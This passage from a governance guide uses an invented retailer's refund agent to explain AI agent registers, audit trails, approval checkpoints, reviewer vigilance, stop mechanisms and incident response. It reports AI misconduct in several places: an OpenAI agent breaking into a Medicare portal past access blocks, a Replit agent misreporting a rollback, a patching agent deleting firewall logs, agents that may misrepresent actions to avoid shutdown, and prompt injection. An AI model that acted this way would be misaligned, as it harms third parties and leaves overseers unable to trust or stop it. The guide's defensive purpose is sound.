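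- **Differentiated by capacity.** The records distinguish between what the agent does independently and what it does on behalf of a particular user. When a clerk asks the agent to pay a claim, it is using her authority, so her lower limit applies.
- **Centrally managed.** One system issues all identities and permissions and keeps track of them, so that the company can notice anomalies and remove identities that it no longer needs.

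The capacity requirement matters most when an agent serves people with different access rights. A healthcare professional told Elsayed and Jones that when someone with access to patient records creates an agent and shares it with a colleague who lacks that access, the colleague can reach the records through the agent.

A company can test for this. In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company. The testers signed in to accounts with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about information those accounts weren't allowed to see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. They compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received.

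IMDA acknowledges that identity systems aren't fully ready for agents. Most are designed for a single user and work poorly when an agent acts for several people or creates other agents. The retailer can avoid some of this difficulty by not letting the refund agent create other agents.

An agent's identity also doesn't prove that the agent still runs on the same model. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* how someone could register an agent, build its reputation and then secretly swap the model. Their remedy ties the identity to a fingerprint of the model and to a responsible human, but they designed it for open networks with no central authority. A retailer that runs its own agent can instead record the model version with every action.

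### Checking the register against the agents that are running

The six agencies recommend comparing the register with the live agents periodically and denying access to any agent that isn't on it. At the retailer, this could be a monthly routine:

1. The security team lists every account and key that software used in the past month to sign in to the payment, order and email systems.
2. It adds the agents that are switched on inside purchased software, and any AI subscriptions that appear in expense claims.
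3. It compares this list with the register.
4. It blocks each unregistered agent until somebody registers it and accepts ownership.
5. It asks the owners of registered agents that did nothing all month whether they still need them, and removes the keys of those they don't. An unused agent with working keys is still useful to an attacker.

Blocking unregistered agents gives teams a reason to register them. Without blocking, the register depends on people remembering to fill in a form.

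The routine will miss an agent that an employee runs through a browser under her own login, because the order system records the agent's actions as hers. Opening 200 orders in a minute, or working through the night, would be a clue. The retailer may learn more by asking staff what they use and promising not to punish anyone who answers.

### What to record about one refund

An audit trail records what an agent did, under whose authority and with what result, in a form that the agent can't alter. The refund for the cracked kettle needs separate entries for the payment, the change to the order and the email. The table shows the entry for the payment.

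| Field | Entry | System that records it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Refund agent, instructions version 14, model version of 3 September | The platform that runs the agent |
| Authority used | Refund policy signed by the head of customer service on 1 September; the agent acted independently | The platform that runs the agent |
| Request | Customer's message at 10:02 about a cracked lid | Messaging system |
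| Data consulted | Order record, photograph and refund policy, as they stood at the time | Order and messaging systems; platform for the policy |
| Action | Return 38 euros to the customer's card | Payment system |
| Limit checked | 38 euros against 100; 41,260 euros so far that day against 90,000 | Payment system |
| Approval | None required for this amount | Payment system |
| Result | Paid at 10:41, with the bank's reference | Payment system |

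The agent records none of these fields, because its entries could be as wrong as the Replit agent's claim about the rollback. The six agencies recommend checking agents' reports against system logs, which is possible only if another system keeps the logs.

The version field is easy to leave out, but if refusals rise on 3 September, it lets the builders see at once that the model changed that day. The data have to be saved as they were when the agent acted, because someone may correct the order record the following week, and an investigator would then judge the agent on facts it never had.

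A refusal needs an entry too, but the payment system won't create one because no money moves. The retailer has to make the platform record every claim that the agent closes without paying. Otherwise the retailer will have almost no records about the customers who weren't paid.

Elsayed and Jones also surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. Seventy-six percent rated audit trails that show an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical, and 80 percent gave the same rating to automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy. An audit trail can't stop a bad payment, and these figures aren't evidence that audit trails prevent harm, because they only measure demand.

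### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the head of logistics owns a second agent, which tracks deliveries. A customer writes that her kettle never arrived. The refund agent queries the delivery agent, which reports the parcel as lost, and the refund agent pays 38 euros. In fact the courier had left the parcel with a neighbour. The refund agent's own records show no error, because they describe a correct refund for a lost parcel.

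To find the mistake, an investigator needs a case number shared by both agents and a record of the handover between them. That record should include what the refund agent asked, under whose authority, when that authority expires, what the delivery agent replied and which data it used. The six agencies call for "recorded grant chains" with expiry times whenever agents delegate, and for a single log of everything that passes between agents.

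The investigator can then work backwards from the payment to the first record that was wrong:

- If the courier's scan said "left with neighbour" and the delivery agent misread it, the head of logistics answers for the misreading.
- If the scan itself said "lost", neither agent misread anything and the retailer should complain to the courier.
- In both cases, the head of customer service answers for letting her agent pay on another agent's word without further evidence.

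IMDA advises that an agent generally shouldn't be able to transfer its authority to another agent. The delivery agent can therefore answer questions for the refund agent without gaining the power to make payments.

Practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that they also want a map of which agents depend on which, including indirect connections. The head of logistics would need this map before switching off the delivery agent, to see that the refund agent relies on its answers. KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) says that a standard protocol for communication between agents makes their exchanges easier to log and trace, but isn't a control by itself.

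### The owner's weekly view

The owner can't read 14,000 refunds a week, so she needs a short summary and a sample of cases. In the invented figures below, the agent pays refunds of up to 60 euros on its own, employees approve refunds between 60 and 100 euros, and the agent refuses about 200 claims a day. The owner or her deputy reads 40 cases a day, half of them refusals.

| Measure | This week | Usual week |
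|---|---|---|
| Refunds paid | 14,100, worth 566,000 euros | 14,000, worth 560,000 euros |
| Highest daily total, against a limit of 90,000 euros | 86,400 euros | 84,000 euros |
| Refunds blocked by a limit | 215 | 210 |
| Attempts at an action the agent isn't allowed to take | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides: refunds that employees changed or rejected | 40 of 2,100 | 42 of 2,100 |
| Errors: wrong payments in a sample of 140 | 2 | 1 |
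| Errors: wrong refusals in a sample of 140 | 9 | 3 |
| Reversals: refusals overturned after a complaint | 14 | 12 |

Most of this is ordinary variation, including the second wrong payment in a sample of 140, where one is usual. But if the agent's error rate hadn't changed, chance would produce nine or more wrong refusals, instead of the usual three, less than once in 200 weeks. The sample suggests that the agent wrongly refused about 90 customers that week, up from the usual 30.

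She would not have noticed the problem from the other figures. Wrong refusals don't show up in spending, and reversals have hardly risen because customers take time to complain and many never do. She opens the nine cases, finds that most of the photographs are dark, and sends claims with dark photographs to employees until the builders have fixed the fault.

An attempt at a forbidden action should alert someone the same day rather than wait for the weekly view, even if the system blocked it, because an attacker may be giving the agent instructions. A low number of overrides can mean either that the agent is making good decisions or that reviewers have stopped checking its work.

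### What boards receive now

The National Association of Corporate Directors surveyed 132 directors of listed companies in June 2026, and 65 percent put AI among the top five issues on their agendas, up from 27 percent in early 2025, according to Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* (2026).

Two other surveys, conducted in late 2025 and early 2026, found that far fewer boards discussed AI regularly. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) surveyed 772 directors and executives worldwide. IESE Business School's survey of 130 directors and chief executives in 24 countries put the figure at 15 percent, and another 36 percent said their board discussed AI just once a year, as The Corner's *AI being integrated slowly into board agendas, according to IESE study* reports. Boards may well discuss AI more often now.

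The consultancy Protiviti found that 63 percent of organisations with high returns from AI discussed it at every board meeting, compared with 13 percent of those with low returns. It treats this as a sign that board attention improves returns. But high returns could easily lead to more discussion instead, since a board with a successful project has more reason to keep talking about it.

The quality of the information directors receive about AI looks like a bigger problem than how often they meet to discuss it. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covered about 600 directors of US public companies. Only 18 percent rated the metrics they receive linking AI's results and risks to business performance as good or excellent. Directors also can't easily make up for poor information with their own knowledge. Only 27 percent considered specialised expertise very important when choosing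 the next board member, compared with 81 percent for fit with the board's culture. The board page should therefore make sense to someone who has never used an AI agent.

These surveys cover AI in general, and a board could discuss AI at every meeting without ever seeing a list of the company's agents. KPMG suggests that directors ask management whether it has a company-wide view of where AI systems are used, what they may do and who is responsible for them. Management can answer by showing directors the register.

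### The board's quarterly page

PwC offers boards thirteen sample metrics for AI. Four concern risk, including the percentage of AI uses that the company has assigned to a risk tier and the percentage of significant incidents that it fixed on time. These percentages cover only the AI uses and incidents that the company knows about. A retailer could report that it had classified 100 percent of its AI uses while an unregistered agent was changing customers' records.

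The next table is a board page with invented figures for the retailer, which has 34 agents.

| Item | July to September | April to June | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents by risk tier | 3 high, 9 medium, 22 low | 2 high, 8 medium, 17 low | The refund agent is in the high tier. The new high-tier agent orders stock. |
| Agents without an owner | 2 | 0 | The September check found two unregistered agents. Both are blocked. |
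| Limits exceeded | 0 | 0 | The payment system blocked about 2,700 refunds by the refund agent, as intended. |
| Incidents | 1 | 0 | The refund agent wrongly refused about 70 customers who sent dark photographs. The retailer has since paid them 2,800 euros. |
| Time to detect | 8 days | No incident | The owner's sample of refusals revealed the fault. |
| Time to stop | 3 hours | No incident | Employees took over claims with dark photographs. |
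| Decision requested | Raise the refund agent's total limit to 120,000 euros a day from 1 December to 15 January | None | Overpayments on the worst possible day would rise from 54,000 to 72,000 euros. |

A director could easily misread some of these rows. The 2,700 blocked refunds show that the limits worked, whereas a single payment above a limit would mean that the payment system had failed. The count of two agents without owners may be higher than April's count of zero only because the April check was less thorough.

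The incident cost only 2,800 euros, so a page that ranked incidents by cost would probably have left it out. Directors should pay more attention to the eight days it took to detect. If employees read 60 refusals a day instead of 20, they could review the same number of cases in under three days. The extra reading would take two hours a day and cost about 22,000 euros a year. The chief operating officer can approve this expense without the board, but the directors should ask whether he has.

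The page ends with a decision because boards otherwise tend to focus on the past. Associations Now reports that in a survey by Board Intelligence, which sells software for board papers, 41 percent of respondents said their board spent at least half its meeting time reviewing past performance. Before raising the limit, the directors might ask whether the builders have fixed the fault with dark photographs, since there will be more claims and less daylight in December.

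### Logs that nobody reads, or that the agent can change

The six agencies warn that agents' logs can become very large, with much of the content repetitive or irrelevant. Storage, the usual worry, is cheap for the refund agent. If each of its 2,200 daily decisions takes up one megabyte, including the photograph, a year's records come to about 800 gigabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them costs about 16 euros a month.

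The main expense with agents' logs is reading them. IMDA recommends concentrating on high-risk actions such as payments, and setting alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or too many uses of the same tool in a short period. If alerts flag 1 percent of the refund agent's decisions and each takes an employee six minutes to check, the retailer spends about 24,000 euros a year on these checks. A lower threshold would catch more faults, but employees who see mostly false alarms will start to close them unread.

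The records also create a second customer database, containing complaints and photographs of people's kitchens. Where retention law and any open disputes allow, the retailer could delete the photographs after a few months and keep the short entries for longer. Only the owner, the investigators and the auditors need to see the full record.

An agent that can edit its logs can remove evidence of its mistakes, as in the agencies' scenario of the patching agent that deleted firewall logs. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and requiring human approval for any request to delete records. Terminal 3 goes further and records every step its payroll agent takes, including blocked actions, in a ledger that nobody can alter without detection.

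The retailer can achieve much the same with storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones, in an account that neither the agent nor its builders control. Setting this up takes an engineer perhaps a few days. Permanent entries may conflict with privacy law if a customer asks the retailer to erase her data, so they should contain only a case number, with her name and photograph stored separately where somebody can delete them.

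Protected logs can still mislead, because the storage will preserve a hijacked agent's legitimate-looking entries as carefully as any others.

### Purchased agents that reveal little

IMDA warns that it can be hard to find out what information a purchased agent relies on, what it infers from conversations and how it stores data. The AI Agent Index, academic researchers' catalogue of what developers disclose about their agents, found that developers publish much more about capabilities than about safety testing, so buyers should expect to have to ask about both data handling and safety testing.

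If the vendor's answers are poor, the retailer can still record what the agent does in the retailer's own systems. IMDA suggests using the connection between agents and company systems as a checkpoint. Many agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to tools, and a company can log every request that passes through it.

Building such a checkpoint might take an engineer three weeks and cost 7,500 euros at 500 euros a day. It records the purchased agent's request to refund 38 euros, but not the reasons for the request or anything that happens inside the vendor's product. It also creates another store of customer data, on top of whatever the vendor keeps. If the checkpoint's records aren't enough to investigate a wrong refusal, the agent's task should be narrower.

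### Averages that hide harm to a group

Suppose the agent refuses 1,400 claims in a normal week and 30 of those refusals, about 2 percent, are wrong. Customers who write in a second language made 140 of the refused claims, and 12 of those were wrongly refused. The rate of wrong refusals is almost 9 percent for these customers and 1.4 percent for everyone else, but the weekly view shows only the overall rate.

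The owner's sample won't reveal this either. Of the 140 refusals that she and her deputy read, about 14 come from this group, and on average only one of those is wrong. She could increase the number from this group from 14 to 70, and would then expect to find six errors, compared with one in 70 other refusals. The additional 56 cases would take less than three hours and cost about 84 euros a week.

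Comparing refusals intrudes more on privacy for some groups than for others. The retailer can identify the language of a message without asking the customer for more information, but to compare refusals by ethnicity or disability it would have to collect sensitive information that it has no other reason to hold. It can instead test the agent without customer data by submitting pairs of claims with the same facts and the same photograph, one in fluent English and one with a second-language speaker's typical mistakes. If the agent refuses the second version more often, the wording is the likely cause. Test claims can't cover every disadvantage, but they are easy to repeat after each change of model.

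### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

Many agents produce written reasoning as they work. Governance experts told Elsayed and Jones that records of this reasoning are a "gold-mine" for finding faults because they show the steps an agent took to reach a decision. However, IMDA warns that the reasoning may not be a faithful explanation of what the agent did. It cites research by Anthropic in which models given a hint to the answer often used the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

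The reasoning can still be useful. Google and several Singapore government bodies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, and it often included personal details that the application didn't need. In its reasoning, the agent sometimes treated those details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had been given. This suggested specific changes to its instructions.

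The testers first saw the mistake in the agent's output and used the reasoning only to look for a cause. Relying on the reasoning to judge whether an agent was right is riskier. Dayos's reviewer audits a sample of reasoning chains every two weeks, and could miss a wrong decision behind a plausible chain without also opening the ticket.

The retailer can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause. If the agent's explanation for refusing a claim is that the photograph was blurred, an employee can submit the same claim with a sharp photograph to a copy of the agent that can't make payments. If the copy still refuses, something else probably caused the refusal. Because an agent may decide identical cases differently, she should submit each version of the claim perhaps 20 times. At 5 cents a run, the 40 runs cost 2 euros, so most of the expense is her time.

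Storing the reasoning also creates a privacy risk. The reasoning may repeat the customer's personal details and add guesses about her, such as that she is probably lying about the crack. The retailer should delete it sooner than the rest of the audit trail. Until then, a customer who requests her data may be entitled to read it.

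## Human approval, stopping an agent and responding to incidents

The retailer took eight days to notice that its agent was refusing claims with dark photographs. It could correct those mistakes by paying the customers late, but it can't recall a payment it should not have made. A person therefore has to approve some actions before the agent takes them. For the rest, somebody has to be able to stop the agent quickly.

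### Where approval checkpoints belong

An approval checkpoint requires an agent to wait for a human decision. IMDA recommends checkpoints before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or doing something that could make the company liable, and before irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data. It also recommends them for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's work. Users can also set their own checkpoints, for example on purchases above a certain amount.

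Taken literally, this advice would require the refund agent to stop before every payment, because no payment is reversible. At two minutes each, reviewing all 2,000 refunds would take about 67 hours of work a day and cost 2,000 euros at 30 euros an hour. Reviewing 200 selected refunds would take under seven hours and cost 200 euros.

The choice of those 200 matters a great deal. Under the earlier rule, an employee approved every refund above 60 euros, which came to 300 a day and let through every suspicious claim for less. A better selection might look like this:

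| Refunds that wait for approval | Number a day | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80 euros | 90 | The largest payments |
| Customer's third refund in three months, or later | 40 | Possible fraud |
| Far from the usual refund for that product | 40 | Unusual behaviour by the agent |
| Message or photograph containing text that looks like an instruction | 10 | Possible prompt injection |
| Chosen at random | 20 | Faults that nobody anticipated |

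The agent shouldn't make this selection, because if it misreads a claim, it may also fail to detect anything odd about it. The payment system can apply most of these rules, and a separate filter can search the messages and photographs.

The retailer also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. IMDA recommends denying an action by default if the approval process fails, for instance because the human supervisors are unreachable. If the payment system approved any refund that had waited for an hour, a fraudster could get refunds by submitting claims at night, when nobody is reviewing them.

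### What a reviewer needs to see

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear, because long logs and raw data are hard to interpret. It also suggests varying the reviewer's task. Reviewers can accept or reject a simple request, but letting them edit a complicated plan may be more productive. For a high-risk action, the company can require them to write down their reasons before they decide.

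One of IMDA's case studies shows how the Chinese technology company Tencent applies this to CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its own engineers use. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without approval but has to ask before it does anything riskier:

- Permission to edit files lasts for one session.
- Permission to run a command on the computer is permanent for that project or command.
- Requests to the internet need approval.
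- For outside tools, rules specify which ones the agent may use, which need approval and which it may never use. A newly connected tool server also needs a trust check.

Engineers can loosen these settings for a prototype with no access to live systems and tighten them for a project that handles secrets or sensitive data.

When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it explains the command in plain language, including any side effects. In Tencent's example, the command copies a database into a compressed backup file. The explanation gives the file's location and states that the original database won't change. An engineer who couldn't read the command would understand it from this explanation, but the explanation doesn't mention that the backup will also copy any personal data in the database. Such explanations should include what could go wrong as well as what the command does.

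Permanent approval is the riskiest part of the design, because a command that an engineer approves on Monday may do something different on Friday. To address this, Tencent monitors commands for signs of tampering and asks for approval again if one looks suspicious. For example, if an engineer approved a command that fetches a page of documentation and a later version also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval. This works only if the monitoring recognises the change, and the case study gives no figures on how often it does, or on how often engineers reject a request.

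For a 90-euro refund on a coffee machine, the reviewer should see the customer's message, the full-size photograph, the order, the customer's earlier refunds and the reason the system held the payment, all taken directly from the retailer's systems. If she sees only the agent's summary, "photograph shows cracked housing", she cannot check whether it is true.

She also needs to know the agent's typical mistakes. X0PA, a recruitment software company in another of IMDA's case studies, trains recruiters to recognise when its agents may have misjudged an unconventional career. The retailer could show its reviewers ten dark photographs that the agent got wrong.

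### How approval turns into routine clicking

Suppose two of the 200 refunds are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything without looking is right 198 times and finishes in ten minutes instead of almost seven hours. She will seldom hear about the two errors, since customers who receive too much money rarely complain, and her manager will be pleased that the queue is empty.

Even people who try hard miss rare things. In an experiment reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. The errors the retailer's reviewers would be looking for are about as rare, at roughly one in a hundred.

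The reviewer also sees what the agent recommends, which can create automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

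| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. A customer service clerk who has spent six months examining photographs of kettles is unlikely to do better.

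Training in AI may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues ran a small randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Those given the normal recommendations averaged 85 percent, while those given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases averaged 73 percent. The trial didn't include untrained doctors, so the course may have helped, but it didn't stop the errors from lowering the doctors' scores.

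Improving an agent can make people worse at reviewing its work. Dell'Acqua's working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with AI assistance. Those given the higher-quality AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those given a lower-quality one. If the same is true of people reviewing refunds, the retailer should check its reviewers again whenever the supplier improves the model.

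One remedy is to hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this among other techniques in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The techniques reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Reviewers will probably complain, so the retailer could limit the method to the largest payments.

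#### What experienced users do

These experiments last an hour or two, but reviewers work with an agent for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used records of real work, including sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent.

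These users also interrupted the agent more often. According to jc-aiwiki, a set of unofficial notes on the study, the interruption rate was 5 percent among people with about ten sessions and around 9 percent among experienced users. Experienced users seem to have kept paying attention, but by watching the agent and stepping in rather than approving each step. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their preferences.

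The study doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or what mistakes they missed. It is also a company's account of how people use its own product. Even if watching works well for programmers, it would work badly for the refund agent. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but by the time somebody intervenes in a refund, the customer has the money.

### Override rates, response times and planted errors

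IMDA suggests two measures of whether reviewers are still checking the agent's actions carefully. The first is the override rate, the share of actions that reviewers change or reject. A low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. The second is the time reviewers take to respond, and very short times may indicate fatigue or automation bias.

Both measures are hard to interpret. For example, Resilient Cyber cites a 93 percent approval rate for agents' permission requests. That rate would be excellent if 93 percent of the requests were harmless, but alarming if only 80 percent were.

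Planting known errors can show whether a low override rate comes from a good agent or from inattentive reviewers. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. The retailer could add ten invented claims a week to the review queue, each of which the agent appears to have approved wrongly. Suppose reviewers see 1,400 real refunds a week and override 14 of them, an override rate of 1 percent. After four weeks and 40 planted errors, the results might be either of these:

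| | Careful review | Routine clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 38 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Share caught | 95% | 35% |
| Estimated real errors a week (14 divided by the share caught) | 15 | 40 |
| Real errors that reach customers each week | 1 | 26 |

The override rate is the same in both columns. The estimates assume that every override was correct and that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. They are also rough. With only 40 planted errors, a result of 35 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 22 to 50 percent. A sample this size is enough to distinguish careful review from approving without checking, but not to rank two good reviewers.

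The planted claims need fake orders that are flagged in the payment system, so that the retailer loses no money if a reviewer misses an error. Reviewers should know that the retailer plants errors but not which claims contain them. If their bonuses depend on the results, they will start warning each other. If a reviewer scores low, the owner should check the workload first, since nobody can examine a photograph properly in 20 seconds.

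Response times are more informative alongside a record of whether the reviewer opened the photograph. An experienced clerk may fairly approve an obvious case in 20 seconds, but a clerk who approves a damage claim in four seconds without opening the photograph hasn't reviewed it. IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. The retailer shouldn't assume that such a reviewer is careless, because she may be the only one examining the evidence.

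### What it takes to stop an agent

If claims arrive evenly through the day, the refund agent receives about 83 an hour. If it paid the 100-euro maximum on every claim, it would pay out about 8,300 euros an hour, roughly 5,000 of it overpayment. If the fault began at ten in the evening and nobody checked until eight the next morning, the agent would pay out about 83,000 euros without reaching the total limit. An attacker who sent hundreds of false claims in an hour could do the same damage much faster.

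The owner can't always be available, so the retailer needs a rota of named people, and whoever is on duty must be able to stop the agent without asking anyone. People hesitate because they fear a false alarm, but stopping the agent for an hour leaves 83 claims, which employees could handle in just over eight hours for about 250 euros. An hour's delay in a real emergency costs 5,000 euros in overpayments. Stopping is therefore worthwhile even if the chance of a serious fault is only about one in 20. The owner should tell the people on the rota about the one-in-20 figure and thank anyone who raises a false alarm.

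**A mechanism outside the agent's control.** An instruction to stop works only if the agent complies, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. The reliable method is to make the payment system refuse every command from the agent's identity. The block has to take effect immediately. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker can keep using sensitive functions because the agent relies on stored authorisation decisions. The same mechanism should also cancel queued payments and block the agent's email, or the agent may keep promising refunds that it can no longer pay.

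**A safe state for unfinished work.** At any moment, some claims will be partly complete. The retailer has to decide in advance what happens to each of them:

| Where the agent stopped | Danger | What employees do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a photograph | The customer's reply goes unread | Direct replies to the staff queue |
| Approved the claim but hasn't paid | The decision may be part of the fault | Decide the claim again |
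| Paid but hasn't marked the order | Someone pays the customer twice | Mark the order from the payment system's records before anyone handles the claim |
| Marked the order but hasn't emailed | The customer doesn't know and complains | Send a standard message |

Agents that change software are harder to stop safely. Stopping one halfway through restructuring a database may leave the database unusable, so the agent's owner needs a way to complete the step or restore the previous version.

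**Rehearsal.** Once a quarter, the retailer should stop the agent without warning the person on duty, including at least once at night. It should measure the time between the alarm and the last payment, then have employees work through some of the unfinished claims. The first rehearsal will probably reveal an expired password or a phone number that nobody answers, which the retailer can fix before a real incident.

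#### Knight Capital in 2012

The SEC's first market access case, against the broker Knight Capital, showed how expensive it can be to lack these arrangements, though no AI was involved. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had failed to copy new trading software to one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, a disused function on that server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million.

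Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight also had no procedures for such an emergency, so its engineers tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there as well.

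The refund agent's limits prevent it from losing money on that scale. But its engineers would also be tempted to repair it while it runs, particularly if stopping it means handing 2,000 claims a day to their colleagues.

### Responding to an incident

Once the person on duty has stopped the agent, the retailer can follow a fixed sequence:

1. **Stop** the agent, or at least the part of its work that does harm.
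2. **Preserve the records.** Somebody copies the audit trail, the agent's instructions and the model version before anyone changes them.
3. **Repair the harm**, by paying customers whom the agent wrongly refused, for example, or closing a security hole.
4. **Notify** the people affected and anyone else who needs to act.
5. **Find the cause.**
6. **Decide whether to resume.**

Engineers often want to look for the cause first, as Knight's did. A less obvious mistake is to make repairs before saving the evidence, because a corrected instruction overwrites the faulty one. Repair and notification can happen at the same time, and neither should wait for a full explanation. If the agent emails one customer's address and order to another, EU data protection law may require the retailer to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it. The law allows the company to supply details later, so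 it should meet the deadline even if its investigation is unfinished.

#### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching spending on medicine during an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent first used the portal normally, and that ministers said it then got around blocks on certain information.

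OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by email that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the email and reconstructs the response to the incident from documents that the government released on 23 November.

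| Event | Date, Australian time |
|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June, between 4 and 5 am (18 June in the United States) |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42 am |
| Services Australia's security team sees the email | 11 September, 2.12 pm |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September |
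| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 19 September |
| The government announces it | 24 September |

Nobody stopped the agent, because nobody noticed what it was doing. The portal's owner also missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed it might never have come to light without the company's email. OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff halt training if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

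**Records.** OpenAI had kept records, and it found the breach by reviewing billions of test and training runs. But it began looking for such incidents only after its agents had attacked other organisations in July. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data. An alert on 18 June, when the agent first ran its own instructions on someone else's server, would have cost far less.

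OpenAI couldn't repair the portal because it belonged to someone else, so the flaw stayed open until Services Australia heard about it. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it too. About five weeks passed between OpenAI's record of the incident and the portal's closure, and OpenAI accounts for four of those weeks.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay in notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since Services Australia also took several days to confirm the flaw. But OpenAI could have sent a warning on the first day and the evidence later. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information.

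OpenAI caused further delay by writing to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone there saw the message. The agency then rated the incident low-impact, and the AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it for another week. A ministerial aide suggested briefing the institute soon because "we will get asked when they were advised". The retailer should keep named contacts with telephone numbers for its payment provider, its vendor and the data protection regulator, and make sure somebody reads its own security inbox at weekends.

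### What Australia has decided since

A committee of the Australian parliament examined the breach and wrote to the prime minister on 12 October, recommending that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Government agencies also responded to the breach with a rapid review of their own arrangements. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the recommendations include a possible offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. The government hasn't published the full review, and the prime minister suggested this was for national security reasons.

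None of this has changed the law so far. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review recommends that officials consider reporting deadlines but creates no duty to report. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

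The committee's final report, published in late November, made 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), these include clear deadlines for reporting incidents and a rule barring regulators from using information in certain compulsory reports to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise a company on other evidence.

This protection is probably sensible, though it may look like leniency to the victims. A company that expects a fine for every report has a strong reason to delay for four weeks, saying that it is still validating the facts. The proposals are aimed at the developers of the most advanced models and wouldn't cover the retailer, but the retailer faces the same problem internally. An engineer who realises that his change caused 300 wrong refusals will report it sooner if he knows that doing so counts in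 his favour.

### Deciding whether to resume

After a few days without the agent, there will be considerable pressure to restart it. Three days' claims amount to 600 hours of work, and customers will be complaining. The owner should decide whether to restart the agent, but the reviewer who approves changes to it should have to agree, because the owner's department has the backlog.

They should first ask the builders to reproduce the fault on a copy of the agent that can't make payments, and then to show over repeated runs that the repaired copy handles the same claims correctly. If the builders can't find the cause, the owner can still restart the agent with less authority, for instance by letting it gather evidence while employees approve every payment. She shouldn't accept "it hasn't happened again" as a finding, because the agent has been switched off.

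Sometimes a system that has been stopped should stay offline. Services Australia's executives began considering how to retire the Medicare portal the day after they took it offline. The portal was old, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to the government's better-protected site for public data.

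## Designing an isolated pilot that tests governance

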